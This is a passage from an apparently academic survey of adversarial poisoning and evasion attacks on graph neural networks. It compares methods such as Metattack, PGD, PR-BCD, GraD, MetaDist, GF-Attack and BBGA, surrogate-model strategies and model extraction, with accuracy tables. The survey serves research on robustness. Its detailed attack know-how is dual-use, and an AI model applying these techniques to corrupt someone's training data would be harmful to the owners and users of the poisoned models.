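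Two of the experiments show that retraining causes most of the harm. In one, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, then tested weights learned from each version of the graph on the other. Weights learned from the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and still gave 83% on the poisoned one. Weights learned from the poisoned graph gave only 52% accuracy on the clean graph. Similarly, the edit in the small example was harmless to u until the threshold moved.

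In the other experiment, they dropped the part of the meta-gradient that passes through the weights. This version raised the error on Cora-ML to only 17.2%, compared with 24.5% for the full attack. A compromise that adds up ordinary gradients from all the training steps reached 21–22% and needed much less memory.

Zügner and Günnemann left open why these particular edits do so much damage. Most of them (71%) added links between nodes of different classes, which makes sense in a homophilic graph. But a baseline called DICE makes only edits that mix the classes, chosen at random using all the true labels, and it raised the error only to 18.0%.

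The greedy search can also miss better sets of edits. The error on Cora-ML was lower, at 21.0%, when Metattack used the true labels of the test nodes instead of predicted ones. Better information should not weaken an attacker who finds the best edits, so at least one of the two searches, and probably both, fell well short of the optimum.

### Treating edges as fractions

Other attacks delay the choice of which links to add or remove. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) give every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping the link between them. Because these numbers can change gradually, the attacker can adjust all of them at once by gradient descent instead of committing to one flip at a time.

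If the numbers add up to more than the budget after an adjustment, the attack lowers them all by the same amount, setting any that fall below 0 to 0, until the sum is within the budget. With a budget of one edit, for example, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This correction is called a projection, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). At the end, the attack draws 20 random sets of flips, using the numbers as probabilities, and keeps the most damaging set that is within the budget.

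The last step can reduce the damage, because a fractional link may have an effect that no real link has. In the seven-node graph, any weight above 0.5 on the link between b and c flips u. An attacker with a budget of one edit could therefore flip u with almost half an edit left over if fractional edits were possible, but a real edit to that link uses the whole budget.

Xu and colleagues designed PGD as an evasion attack, so it keeps the model's weights fixed. By changing 5% of the edges in Cora, it raised a GCN's error from 18.2% to 28.0%. Metattack, which is designed for models that are retrained, raised the same fixed model's error to only 22.7%. For models that the owner can retrain, Xu and colleagues proposed a "min-max" version of PGD that alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the edges. This version raised the error on Cora to 30.8%, against 29.6% for Metattack, but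 they warned that the comparison was not quite fair because the retrained weights might be poor.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that the alternating version is weaker than simply designing an evasion attack and retraining on the result. This is probably because each edge adjustment still treats the current weights as fixed, and so omits the term that matters most in Metattack. They instead applied PGD to meta-gradients, a combination called Meta-PGD. They found that it was often stronger than the greedy Metattack, and that attacks using meta-gradients almost always beat reused evasion edits.

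PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, which rules out large graphs. Geisler and colleagues estimate that such an attack needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for PubMed. Their alternative, PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), works on a random sample of pairs at a time. In each round, the attack adjusts and projects the numbers for the sampled pairs, keeps the pairs that look harmful, and replaces those whose numbers have fallen to zero with new ones. After a set number of rounds, the sampling stops and the attack fine-tunes the numbers for the remaining pairs.

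The memory needed now depends on the size of the sample instead of the square of the number of nodes. This let Geisler and colleagues attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers with 11 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that older methods would have needed about a billion gigabytes. They also changed the loss for attacks on the whole graph, because with the usual loss, much of the attack budget went to nodes that the model already misclassified.

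PR-BCD was also designed for evasion, but for some targeted attacks the victim was also retrained on the edited graph. On Cora-ML, with a budget of half the target's links, the success rate against a GCN was 65% under evasion and 79% after retraining. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, it fell from 92% to 82%. Edits chosen for a fixed model can thus become more or less effective after retraining, and these results give no simple rule for predicting which.

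Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, turned PR-BCD into a true poisoning attack by adding meta-gradients. They compared it with the evasion version on the same models, using 20 labelled nodes per class and a budget of 5% of the edges. The table gives the accuracy after each attack for a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

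| Model | Dataset | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Citeseer | 68% | 41% | 40% |
| GCN | Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% |
| GCN | PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% |
| GAT | Citeseer | 62% | 27% | 41% |
| GAT | Cora | 69% | 22% | 48% |
| GAT | PubMed | 73% | 38% | 41% |

Poisoning is usually harder, and for the GAT it did less damage on all three datasets. The exception is the GCN on PubMed, where accuracy fell to 12%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of labels. Only 60 of PubMed's nearly 20,000 nodes had labels in this test, so an attacker who disrupts the flow of information from those nodes can mislead the model about nearly all the others.

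Poisoning did much less damage when the test nodes joined the graph only after training. The GCN's accuracy on Cora then fell from 75% to 68%, compared with 78% to 46% in the table. Part of the damage in the usual setting probably comes from poisoned links that are still attached to the test nodes when the model classifies them.

These falls in accuracy are far larger than those Metattack caused in 2019, but the figures are not directly comparable. Zügner and Günnemann used 10% of the nodes as labelled examples, about twice as many as Erdogan and colleagues used on Cora, and they required the edited graph to keep nearly the same distribution of links.

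### What the attacker has access to

Nettack and Metattack use the weights or gradients of a model that the attacker trained, which can make them look like white-box attacks. Zügner and Günnemann state that their attacker has no access to the victim's parameters or outputs and doesn't know its architecture. The GCNs they attacked had a non-linear layer that the attacker's model lacked, and other victims were quite different types of model, so their success rates already include some transfer between models. Ngo and colleagues, and Peng and Xu, class this setting as gray-box.

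Both attacks assume full access to the data, and limiting that access can weaken them considerably. When Zügner and Günnemann gave Metattack access to only 30% of the nodes, changes equal to 10% of the edges raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when it had the whole graph. On Citeseer, the error rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%. Nettack was less sensitive when it could edit the target directly, and still did significant damage with 10% of the graph, but its influencer attacks needed about 75%.

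Other work in this area assumes access to the victim. Geisler and colleagues calculate gradients on the victim model itself, and the attacker in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues also knows every defence. The poisoner in *Poisoning × Evasion* has partial access, knowing the victim's architecture but not its trained weights.

Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD with SGA, an attack that chooses its edits on a simplified model much like Nettack's. The results give a rough idea of how much direct access helps. On Cora-ML, with a budget of half the target's links, PR-BCD succeeded against a retrained GCN 79% of the time and SGA 64%. With a budget equal to all the target's links, the gap nearly closed, at 97% and 95%. The two attacks also search in different ways, so access may not account for the whole difference.

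An attacker with full access can tailor edits too closely to one training run. Mujkanovic and colleagues used PGD to design edits against ProGNN, a defence that tries to repair the graph while it trains the model. The edits worked after retraining only if the new run used the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. To find edits that worked with other seeds too, they trained several models from different seeds and picked one at random for each step of the attack.

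## Replacing the victim with a surrogate model

An attacker who can't see the victim model usually trains a surrogate model on the same graph, designs edits to it that harm the surrogate, and relies on those edits to harm the victim too. Nettack and Metattack both work this way. Later attacks mostly keep this procedure and try to correct faults in the surrogate's gradients.

### The standard procedure

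*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical use of a surrogate model for untargeted poisoning.

1. Train a surrogate, here Nettack's simplified GCN, on the original graph with the victim's training labels.
2. Record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as pseudo-labels.
3. Choose one edit at a time by the surrogate's gradients, as in Metattack, and retrain the surrogate on the edited graph before each new choice.
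4. Release the edited graph. The owner trains the victim on it, with an architecture, settings and starting weights that the attacker doesn't know.

The attacker gets no feedback from the victim during the attack. If a gradient is a poor estimate of an edit's effect on the surrogate, or if the edit harms the surrogate but not the victim, the attacker won't find out before the edit budget is used up.

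### Budget spent on nodes already misclassified

Metattack measures the damage in step 3 by cross-entropy, which for one node is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the node's pseudo-label. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss keeps rising steeply as $q$ approaches zero, even after the surrogate has begun to misclassify the node. The attack therefore keeps using edits on nodes that are already misclassified.

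The size of the effect follows from the softmax function, with $z_c$ for a node's class scores and $q_c$ for its probabilities. If $t$ is the pseudo-label class, so that $q = q_t$, then

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial z_t} = q(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial z_c} = -q\,q_c \quad (c \neq t)$$

Differentiating $-\log q$ means dividing these by $-q$, which leaves $-(1-q)$ for class $t$ and $q_c$ for each other class. The other classes' probabilities add up to $1-q$, so the absolute values sum to

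$$(1-q) + (1-q) = 2(1-q)$$

This is largest when $q$ is near zero. Liu and colleagues' attack, GraD, drops the logarithm and simply tries to lower $q$. The absolute values then sum to

$$q(1-q) + q(1-q) = 2q(1-q)$$

which peaks at $q = 0.5$ and vanishes at both ends.

| $q$ | Cross-entropy, $2(1-q)$ | Probability loss, $2q(1-q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

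With Cora's seven classes, a node at $q = 0.1$ is misclassified, because at least one other class must have a probability of 0.15 or more. Cross-entropy still gives it nearly twice the weight of a node at $q = 0.5$, while the probability loss gives it about a third of that node's weight. An edge's full gradient depends on both these weights and how much the edge changes each node's scores.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two nodes in a two-class graph. Removing one edge lowers the first node's $q$ from 0.7 to 0.2 and the second's to 0.6. The next edit should target the second node, because the surrogate still classifies it correctly. By the formulas above, cross-entropy gives more weight to the first node (1.6, against 0.8 for the second), while the probability loss gives more to the second (0.48, against 0.32 for the first).

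In tests on Cora, changing 5% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.8% with Metattack and to 71.4% with GraD. On Cora and PolBlogs, GraD did slightly more damage with 3% of the edges than Metattack did with 5%. GraD's advantage also held for other architectures on Cora. It left a GAT 3.4 percentage points less accurate than Metattack did. For GraphSAGE, a GNN that learns how to combine information from a sample of each node's neighbours, the difference was 4.3 points. But GraD's advantage was only 0.2 points for a GAT on Citeseer, and on PolBlogs GraphSAGE was more accurate under GraD than under Metattack.

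### Representations specific to one architecture

A better loss doesn't help if the surrogate represents the nodes differently from the victim. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks*, argue that training a classifier makes this mismatch likely. Training gathers each class into a cluster but does nothing to preserve which nodes were close to each other in the original graph. A node might be nearest to class B in the data but nearest to class C in the surrogate's representation. The gradient would then favour edits that push the node towards C, although B might be easier to reach in another model.

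The proposed remedy, SRLIM, adds a second term to the surrogate's training loss. It measures the distance between two nodes by adding up the feature differences along the shortest path between them, then converts the distances into similarities. It does the same with the vectors in the surrogate's last hidden layer and penalizes any mismatch between the two sets of similarities. Plots suggest that the resulting representations vary less between random starts than those of an ordinary GCN.

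The test combined the SRLIM surrogate with the edit-selection method of EpoAtk, an earlier attack that compares several candidate edits by the loss they cause instead of always following the largest gradient. The victims were a GCN whose layer sizes the attacker knew and ChebNet, an older GNN that the GCN simplifies. The table gives misclassification rates in per cent after the attack changed 5% of the edges.

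| Victim | Dataset | No attack | Metattack | EpoAtk | SRLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Citeseer | 32.2 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| GCN | Cora | 18.9 | 26.8 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| GCN | Cora-ML | 17.7 | 21.9 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| ChebNet | Citeseer | 31.5 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| ChebNet | Cora | 20.6 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| ChebNet | Cora-ML | 18.2 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

The paper gives stronger evidence that attacks transfer poorly between architectures than that SRLIM, its new surrogate, fixes the problem. On Cora-ML, SRLIM added 11.7 points to the GCN's error but only 1.4 to ChebNet's. Against ChebNet, it improved on EpoAtk by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the paper reports no measure of spread, so such small differences are hard to judge.

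The Cora-ML results also show that an attack can be stronger than another when the victim matches the surrogate but weaker when it doesn't. EpoAtk did far more damage than Metattack to the GCN but less to ChebNet. In the GraD tests, where the attacker no longer knew the victim's layer sizes, EpoAtk was clearly weaker than Metattack even against a GCN on Cora-ML. Its earlier advantage may have depended on knowing such details.

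### Noisy gradients

Even for a fixed architecture, the gradient from one training run is unreliable. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) identifies three sources of error and presents a poisoning attack, AtkSE, with a correction for each.

The most basic error comes from using a gradient to predict the effect of adding a complete link. In the seven-node graph from the previous section, a link of weight $w$ from u to b changes u's average to $(0.4-w)/(2+w)$. The slope at $w=0$ is −0.6, so the gradient predicts that a complete link will lower the average by 0.6, but the average actually falls by 0.4. AtkSE takes the 64 pairs with the most promising gradients and recalculates each gradient at weights between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2. For the link from u to b, averaging the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives a predicted fall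 of 0.37, much closer to the true value. The attacker doesn't retrain the surrogate at these intermediate weights, so the correction misses any change in the link's effect on training.

Random starting weights are another source of error. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on one graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The edge whose flip did more harm had an average gradient of about 0.007, compared with 0.004 for the other, but the values varied so much that a single run could easily rank the two in the wrong order. Averaging over several surrogates would help, but all of them would have to be trained for every edit. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the previous step's accumulated gradient to the new one. Because the graph changes by only one edge per step, earlier gradients are still informative, and reusing them takes almost no extra computation.

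The third error comes from the node features. Changes to them that are far too small to affect the surrogate's accuracy can noticeably alter an edge's gradient. AtkSE therefore averages the gradient over five copies of the graph, each with slightly different random noise in the features.

With 5% of the edges changed, AtkSE lowered the accuracy of GCN and GraphSAGE victims by an average of 1.3 points more than Metattack across four datasets. The gain was mostly smaller for GraphSAGE, and on PolBlogs AtkSE did worse than Metattack, leaving GraphSAGE 1.5 points more accurate. The part of AtkSE that mattered most overall was its reuse of earlier gradients. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 73.7% under the full attack, 75.2% without this reuse, and 75.8% under Metattack.

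When Peng and Xu re-ran the attacks, the ranking depended on the dataset. AtkSE did more damage than Metattack to a GCN on Cora-ML, where accuracy fell to 75.4% under AtkSE and 80.6% under Metattack, but it did less damage on Cora, where accuracy was 77.2% under AtkSE and 75.2% under Metattack.

### Pseudo-labels that go stale

Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, addresses two faults in step 2 of the procedure. The pseudo-labels come from the original graph and stay fixed, so they fit the graph less well as the attack edits it. They also don't record whether the surrogate gave the chosen class a probability of 51% or 99%.

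MetaDist uses two surrogates, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher is first trained on the clean graph and supplies full class probabilities instead of single labels. At each step, the attacker retrains the student on the current graph and looks for edits that make the two models' predictions differ. Retraining the teacher on the edited graph as well would make it a copy of the student, but leaving it unchanged would make its predictions unreliable once the graph is heavily edited. Peng and Xu therefore move the teacher's weights one small step at a time along the student's final training gradient, then take its predictions on the current graph.

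They measure disagreement by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (RKL) divergence. With $p_c$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q_c$ for the student's, it is

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Like GraD's loss, this has almost no gradient for nodes that the student classifies with confidence, rightly or wrongly. With only two classes, its gradient size is

$$2q(1-q)\,\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right|$$

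which is GraD's weight multiplied by the gap between the two models' log-odds. If the teacher is 99% sure of the original class, the values at $q$ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are about 1.2, 2.3 and 0.4. GraD weights the nodes at 0.1 and 0.9 equally, but RKL gives the misclassified node almost three times as much weight as the safe one. It therefore continues to push nodes that have only just crossed the boundary. This fits Peng and Xu's finding that GraD's misclassifications were mostly made with 40% to 70% confidence and MetaDist's with close to 100%.

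Peng and Xu also say that RKL's larger gradients give a clearer signal. Gradient size alone can't explain the improvement, however, because the attack picks the highest-scoring pair, and multiplying every score by the same number would not change which pair it picks. The difference in relative weights is a more likely cause.

The experiments used Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs and Cora-ML, with labels for 10% of the nodes, a budget of 5% of the edges and a two-layer GCN as the surrogate. The two undefended victims were a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GAT, which has a different architecture from the surrogate. The table gives each victim's mean accuracy in per cent over ten trainings, alongside the result of the most damaging earlier attack in each case. Metacon, one of the earlier attacks, adds to the loss a contrastive term, which rewards a model for telling similar and dissimilar nodes apart.

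| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Best earlier attack | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 82.8 | 69.5 (GraD) | 67.2 |
| Cora | GAT | 84.4 | 79.6 (Metacon) | 78.6 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 72.1 | 60.5 (GraD) | 57.6 |
| Citeseer | GAT | 73.3 | 67.9 (Metacon) | 66.6 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 95.2 | 74.0 (Metacon) | 68.1 |
| PolBlogs | GAT | 95.4 | 82.5 (Metacon) | 75.6 |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 85.6 | 75.4 (AtkSE) | 73.8 |
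| Cora-ML | GAT | 85.6 | 76.9 (AtkSE) | 76.8 |

MetaDist had the best average in every row, although the last is effectively a tie. It was still much less effective when the architecture changed. The GAT lost 37% as much accuracy as the GCN on Cora, 46% as much on Citeseer, and about three quarters as much on the other two datasets.

Peng and Xu also attacked three defended models, RGCN, ProGNN and SimPGCN, on Cora and PolBlogs. All three build on graph convolution, so attacking them tests transfer between architectures less than attacking the GAT does. On PolBlogs, ProGNN held up best, with its accuracy falling from 95.6% to 85.6%, while the other two fell to about 68%.

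Most of MetaDist's strength comes from the loss. Replacing RKL with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which again gives lost nodes the most weight, raised the GCN's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Keeping the teacher fixed raised it by 1 to 4 points, so stale labels are a smaller problem. Peng and Xu expect the changing teacher to help with transfer too, since the edits are then not tuned to one fixed model. But they compare fixed and changing teachers only on the GCN, so it's unclear whether changing the teacher helped against the GAT.

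Results against a different architecture also vary a great deal between papers. The attack lowered a GAT's accuracy on Citeseer by 8.1 points in the GraD paper, but by 1.6 points in Peng and Xu's tests, which used the same budget and share of labels. The GAT's accuracy without poisoning also differed, at 68.2% and 73.3%, so the two groups probably trained it differently or used different versions of the dataset.

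### Perturbing the surrogate's weights

Another way to avoid tuning edits to one model is to change the surrogate slightly before attacking it. Jain and Dutta (2024) do this in *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*. Their attack adds new nodes with chosen features and links, without changing the existing nodes or the links between them. It is an evasion attack because they design the new nodes using a surrogate, then run a separately trained model on the enlarged graph without retraining it.

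Training brings a model to a low point of its loss, and the gradients around that point may be specific to that model. Jain and Dutta therefore move the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that increases its training loss, then use the modified surrogate to design the new nodes. A small move has little effect, but a large one makes the surrogate a poor classifier and weakens the attack.

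In a simple version of the attack on Cora, this method lowered a GAT's accuracy from 35.4% to 32.5% when the surrogate was a GCN, and a GCN's from 36.7% to 34.2% when the surrogate was a GAT. When the architectures matched, it lowered accuracy by less than one point, as one would expect if it mainly helps transfer. But in a stronger version, which also searches more varied directions for the new nodes' features, it lowered accuracy on Cora by 0.5 to 0.9 points whether or not the architectures matched. The wider search itself lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

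These gains may not carry over to poisoning, where the edits also change the victim's weights. The closest equivalents in poisoning are AtkSE, which reuses gradients from earlier surrogates, and Mujkanovic and colleagues' attack on ProGNN, which chooses randomly among several trained models.

### Building a surrogate from the victim's answers

An attacker without the training labels can't do step 1 of the standard procedure, but may get substitute labels from the victim model. In model extraction, the attacker queries the victim with nodes, including their features and links, records the classes or probabilities it returns, and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. The attacker can then use these outputs as training labels when retraining the surrogate on edited graphs.

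*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve extraction attacks on ten graphs by fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the surrogate and the victim agree. On Cora, one of the simpler attacks reached 68.5% fidelity with 54 queries and 87.5% with 2,031. When the victim returned only the predicted class instead of probabilities, fidelity hardly changed on Cora and rose from 63% to 72% on RomanEmpire, a heterophilic graph built from Wikipedia text. *Dagger* (2026) describes extraction under tighter limits, with class labels only and queries capped at 5% of the victim's training graph. In one of its scenarios, the attacker then uses the copy to design inputs for attacking the victim, which would normally count as evasion rather than poisoning.

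Zhao and colleagues also tried every pairing of GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE as victim and surrogate on four of the graphs. On Cora, mismatched architectures made little difference, and the worst mismatched pair agreed on 83.3% of nodes. On Computers, a graph of products bought together on Amazon, a GCN surrogate agreed with a GCN victim on 76% of nodes, but a GraphSAGE surrogate agreed with it on only 46%, with large variation between runs.

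Most poisoning papers use a GCN as the surrogate, but it copied other architectures particularly poorly on two of the graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, it matched the predictions of a GCN victim on about 83% of nodes, a GAT victim on 45% and a GraphSAGE victim on 42%. On RomanEmpire, it matched a GraphSAGE victim on 38.5% of nodes, compared with 92.3% for a GraphSAGE surrogate.

A surrogate sometimes copied the victim more closely when their architectures differed. On ogbn-arxiv, a GraphSAGE surrogate agreed with a GAT victim on 90.9% of nodes, compared with 80.7% for a GAT surrogate. On RomanEmpire, GraphSAGE agreed with a GCN victim on 82.7% of nodes, compared with 63.1% for a GCN surrogate. An attacker can therefore use queries to find a surrogate that behaves like the victim, but can't safely infer the victim's architecture from that of the closest surrogate.

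High fidelity doesn't guarantee a good surrogate for poisoning. Zhao and colleagues didn't poison any victims, but they tested whether extracted copies keep watermarks, which are secret responses that owners train into a model so that they can recognize copies. On the Computers dataset, one watermark worked every time on the original model and never on the copies, although the copies typically agreed with the original on 84% of ordinary nodes.

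The attacker also wouldn't learn which nodes the owner had labelled, which could matter a great deal where labels are scarce. The PubMed test by Erdogan and colleagues, for example, had 60 labelled nodes. An attacker with thousands of query answers would have more labels than the owner, but wouldn't know which 60 nodes to disrupt.

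## Attacks without a copy of the victim: graph spectra, heuristics and queries

An attacker who lacks the owner's labels can also try to attack without training a substitute for the victim. Some attacks use the graph's eigenvalues to find edits that should disturb any model that averages over neighbours. Others follow simple rules about which links to change, or search by trial and error using the victim's outputs. Even the poisoning attacks among them often choose edits as if the victim would never be retrained.

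### Graph models as filters

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a graph, the matrix is usually the normalised adjacency matrix $S = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $A$ records the links and $D$ the number of links per node, or the normalised Laplacian $L = I - S$. $S$ and $L$ have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue $\mu$ of $S$, which lies between −1 and 1, corresponds to the eigenvalue $1-\mu$ of $L$.

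The graph spectrum matters for GNNs because a GCN layer smooths features across links. If two linked nodes have feature values 3 and 1, these values are the sum of a shared part, (2, 2), and a difference, (1, −1). A GCN layer replaces each value with the average of the two, which keeps the shared part and removes the difference. In larger graphs, a GCN mostly keeps eigenvectors with small Laplacian eigenvalues, which vary little between linked nodes, and weakens those with large eigenvalues, which vary sharply.

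The filter depends on the links, and the learned weights only recombine the filtered features in the same way for every node. An attacker who can distort the filter might therefore damage the model without knowing its weights.

### GF-Attack

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, built a targeted attack, GF-Attack, on this idea. Their attacker sees the links and node features but not the labels, the victim's parameters or its outputs. They note that the vectors a trained model gives its nodes tend to have low rank, meaning that a few eigenvectors capture most of their content. The attack tries to enlarge the part that those few eigenvectors miss. For a GCN with $K$ layers, it maximizes

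$$\sum_{i=T+1}^{n} (\mu_i'+1)^{2K}\cdot\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lVert u_i^\top X\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_i'$ are the eigenvalues of $S$ after the edit, from largest to smallest, $u_i$ are the eigenvectors and $X$ holds the features. The sums cover only the smallest eigenvalues (128 in the experiments). Components with eigenvalues near −1 normally contribute almost nothing, but with $K=2$, raising an eigenvalue from −0.9 to −0.7 multiplies its term by 81.

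The attack scores every possible flip of a link between the target and another node, then makes the flips with the highest scores. Recomputing the eigenvalues each time would be slow, so it estimates them. If $v$ is an eigenvector scaled so that $v^\top D v = 1$, adding a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ gives

$$\mu' \approx \mu + 2v_iv_j - \mu(v_i^2+v_j^2)$$

and deleting one reverses the sign of the change. The estimate suits large graphs, in which one link makes little difference. It can fail badly in small ones. Linking the ends of a row of three nodes changes the eigenvalues from 1, 0 and −1 to 1, −½ and −½, but the formula gives 1, −1 and 0, as if the spectrum had not changed at all. On Citeseer, the attack took about 13 seconds per target.

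GF-Attack was designed as an evasion attack, so it treats the victim's weights as fixed. The original version also used a different objective for each type of victim, so the attacker had to know the type. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) used the GCN objective against every victim and tested the attack with and without retraining. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each victim lost when the attacker could flip one link per target. SGC is a GCN without the non-linear function. The degree rule chooses which link to flip based on how many links its two ends have.

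| Dataset | Victim | GF-Attack, evasion | GF-Attack, poisoning | Degree rule, poisoning | Random flip, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Cora | SGC | 5.2 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Cora | ChebNet | 4.5 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 4.1 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Citeseer | SGC | 5.3 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Citeseer | ChebNet | 5.0 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The edits did more damage after retraining in all six cases, although the attack does not account for retraining. The spectral calculation did four to five points more damage than the degree rule on Citeseer, but only one point more against SGC on Cora.

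The attacker also doesn't need to know how many layers the victim has. If the sum covers only negative eigenvalues, each $\mu_i'+1$ is less than 1, and a higher power makes it smaller. The objective for many layers is then a lower bound on the objective for fewer, so an attack that raises the many-layer objective should also harm shallower models. On Citeseer, the five-layer objective did best in most tests against victims with two to five layers.

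### Spectral distance

GF-Attack looks at one end of the spectrum. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, instead try to change all of the Laplacian's eigenvalues as much as possible. Their untargeted attack, SPAC, maximizes

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda_i')^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ are the eigenvalues before and after the edits, in order of size. For the row of three nodes, they are 0, 1 and 2. Linking the ends changes them to 0, 1.5 and 1.5, a distance of about 0.71. SPAC searches with the fractional edges of PGD and needs only the links, not even the features. A faster version tracks the 128 lowest and 64 highest eigenvalues and estimates their changes with a formula like GF-Attack's.

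Lin and colleagues tested SPAC as both an evasion attack and a poisoning attack, always against a two-layer GCN. In the poisoning test, they trained the GCN on the edited graph but classified the test nodes on the clean one, so the attack could affect predictions only through the trained weights. The table gives misclassification rates, in per cent, when 5% of the edges were changed. BlogCatalog is a social network of 5,196 nodes.

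| Dataset | No attack | Random | GF-Attack | SPAC | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.4 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 22.2 | 42.7 |
| Citeseer | 29.5 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 33.8 | 49.9 |
| PolBlogs | 12.8 | 12.6 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 47.8 |
| BlogCatalog | 27.6 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 47.8 | 59.0 |

SPAC beat GF-Attack throughout, but it was far weaker than Metattack, which has more information. On Cora, SPAC added 3.8 points to the error and Metattack added 24.3. On PolBlogs, DICE, the random method that uses class labels, raised the error to 24.6%, slightly more than SPAC did. BlogCatalog is the exception, and retraining mattered a great deal there, since the same attack raised the error only to 35.4% under evasion, where the model is not retrained.

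One weakness of the objective is that eigenvalues describe a graph's overall shape but not which node is where. Suppose nodes a, b and c form a row in that order. Deleting the link between b and c and adding one between a and c gives a row with a in the middle. Every node now has different neighbours, but the eigenvalues are the same, so the spectral distance is zero. SPAC would give edits like these a score of zero even though they could do real damage.

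### Poisoning node embeddings

Eigenvalues were first used to attack a different kind of model, DeepWalk. It takes random walks through a graph and gives nodes similar vectors if they often occur near each other on the walks. DeepWalk uses no labels, but a separate classifier can then learn from the vectors. DeepWalk has to run again to produce vectors for an edited graph, so attacks that edit the graph are normally poisoning attacks.

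In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018), Bojchevski and Günnemann used the fact that DeepWalk in effect approximates a matrix built from the links:

$$M = \log\Big(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{bK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(D^{-1}A)^k D^{-1}\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the sum of all the nodes' link counts, $K$ is the maximum distance between two nodes on a walk, and $b$ is a training setting. The minimum error of a low-rank approximation depends on the eigenvalues it leaves out. The attacker can therefore estimate how edits would affect the retrained embedding without rerunning DeepWalk for each one, which turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. The attack needs only the links. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) describes a parallel approach that uses projected gradient descent against DeepWalk and a related method, LINE,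 to harm link prediction.

Chang and colleagues included Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack in their one-link poisoning tests, where it lowered DeepWalk's accuracy by 8.6 points on Cora and 13.2 on Citeseer, and a GCN's by 3.9 and 5.4. GF-Attack lowered the GCN's accuracy more on both datasets, but on Citeseer the older attack was slightly stronger against DeepWalk, the model it was designed for.

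### Labels from clustering

Without labels, an attacker can't run Metattack as designed. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that the attack depends on knowing both the classes and which nodes the owner will train on. On Cora, with a budget of 20% of the edges, Metattack made more edge flips between training nodes than there were original edges between them. When the owner instead trained on the nodes set aside for validation, a GCN's accuracy on the poisoned graph rose from 55.9% to 80.5%.

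The poisoning attack BBGA (Black-Box Gradient Attack) needs the graph's links and features but no labels or queries. It trains a surrogate model without using the victim's labels.

1. Group the nodes by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities between them, and treat the groups as classes.
2. Divide the nodes into five parts. For each part, train a simplified GCN on it and calculate the meta-gradient of the loss on the other four parts.
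3. Discard the half of the node pairs whose five scores vary most, and add up the scores of the others.
4. Flip the pair with the highest total, unless it would link nodes with almost no features in common, and repeat from step 2.

Averaging over the parts spreads the edits across the graph, so they don't depend on one guess about the training set. Zhan and Pei chose new training nodes for each of ten tests and retrained the victim each time. The table gives a GCN's misclassification rate in per cent. Baselines that need labels use the same clusters instead, and all baselines are subject to the same limit on linking dissimilar nodes.

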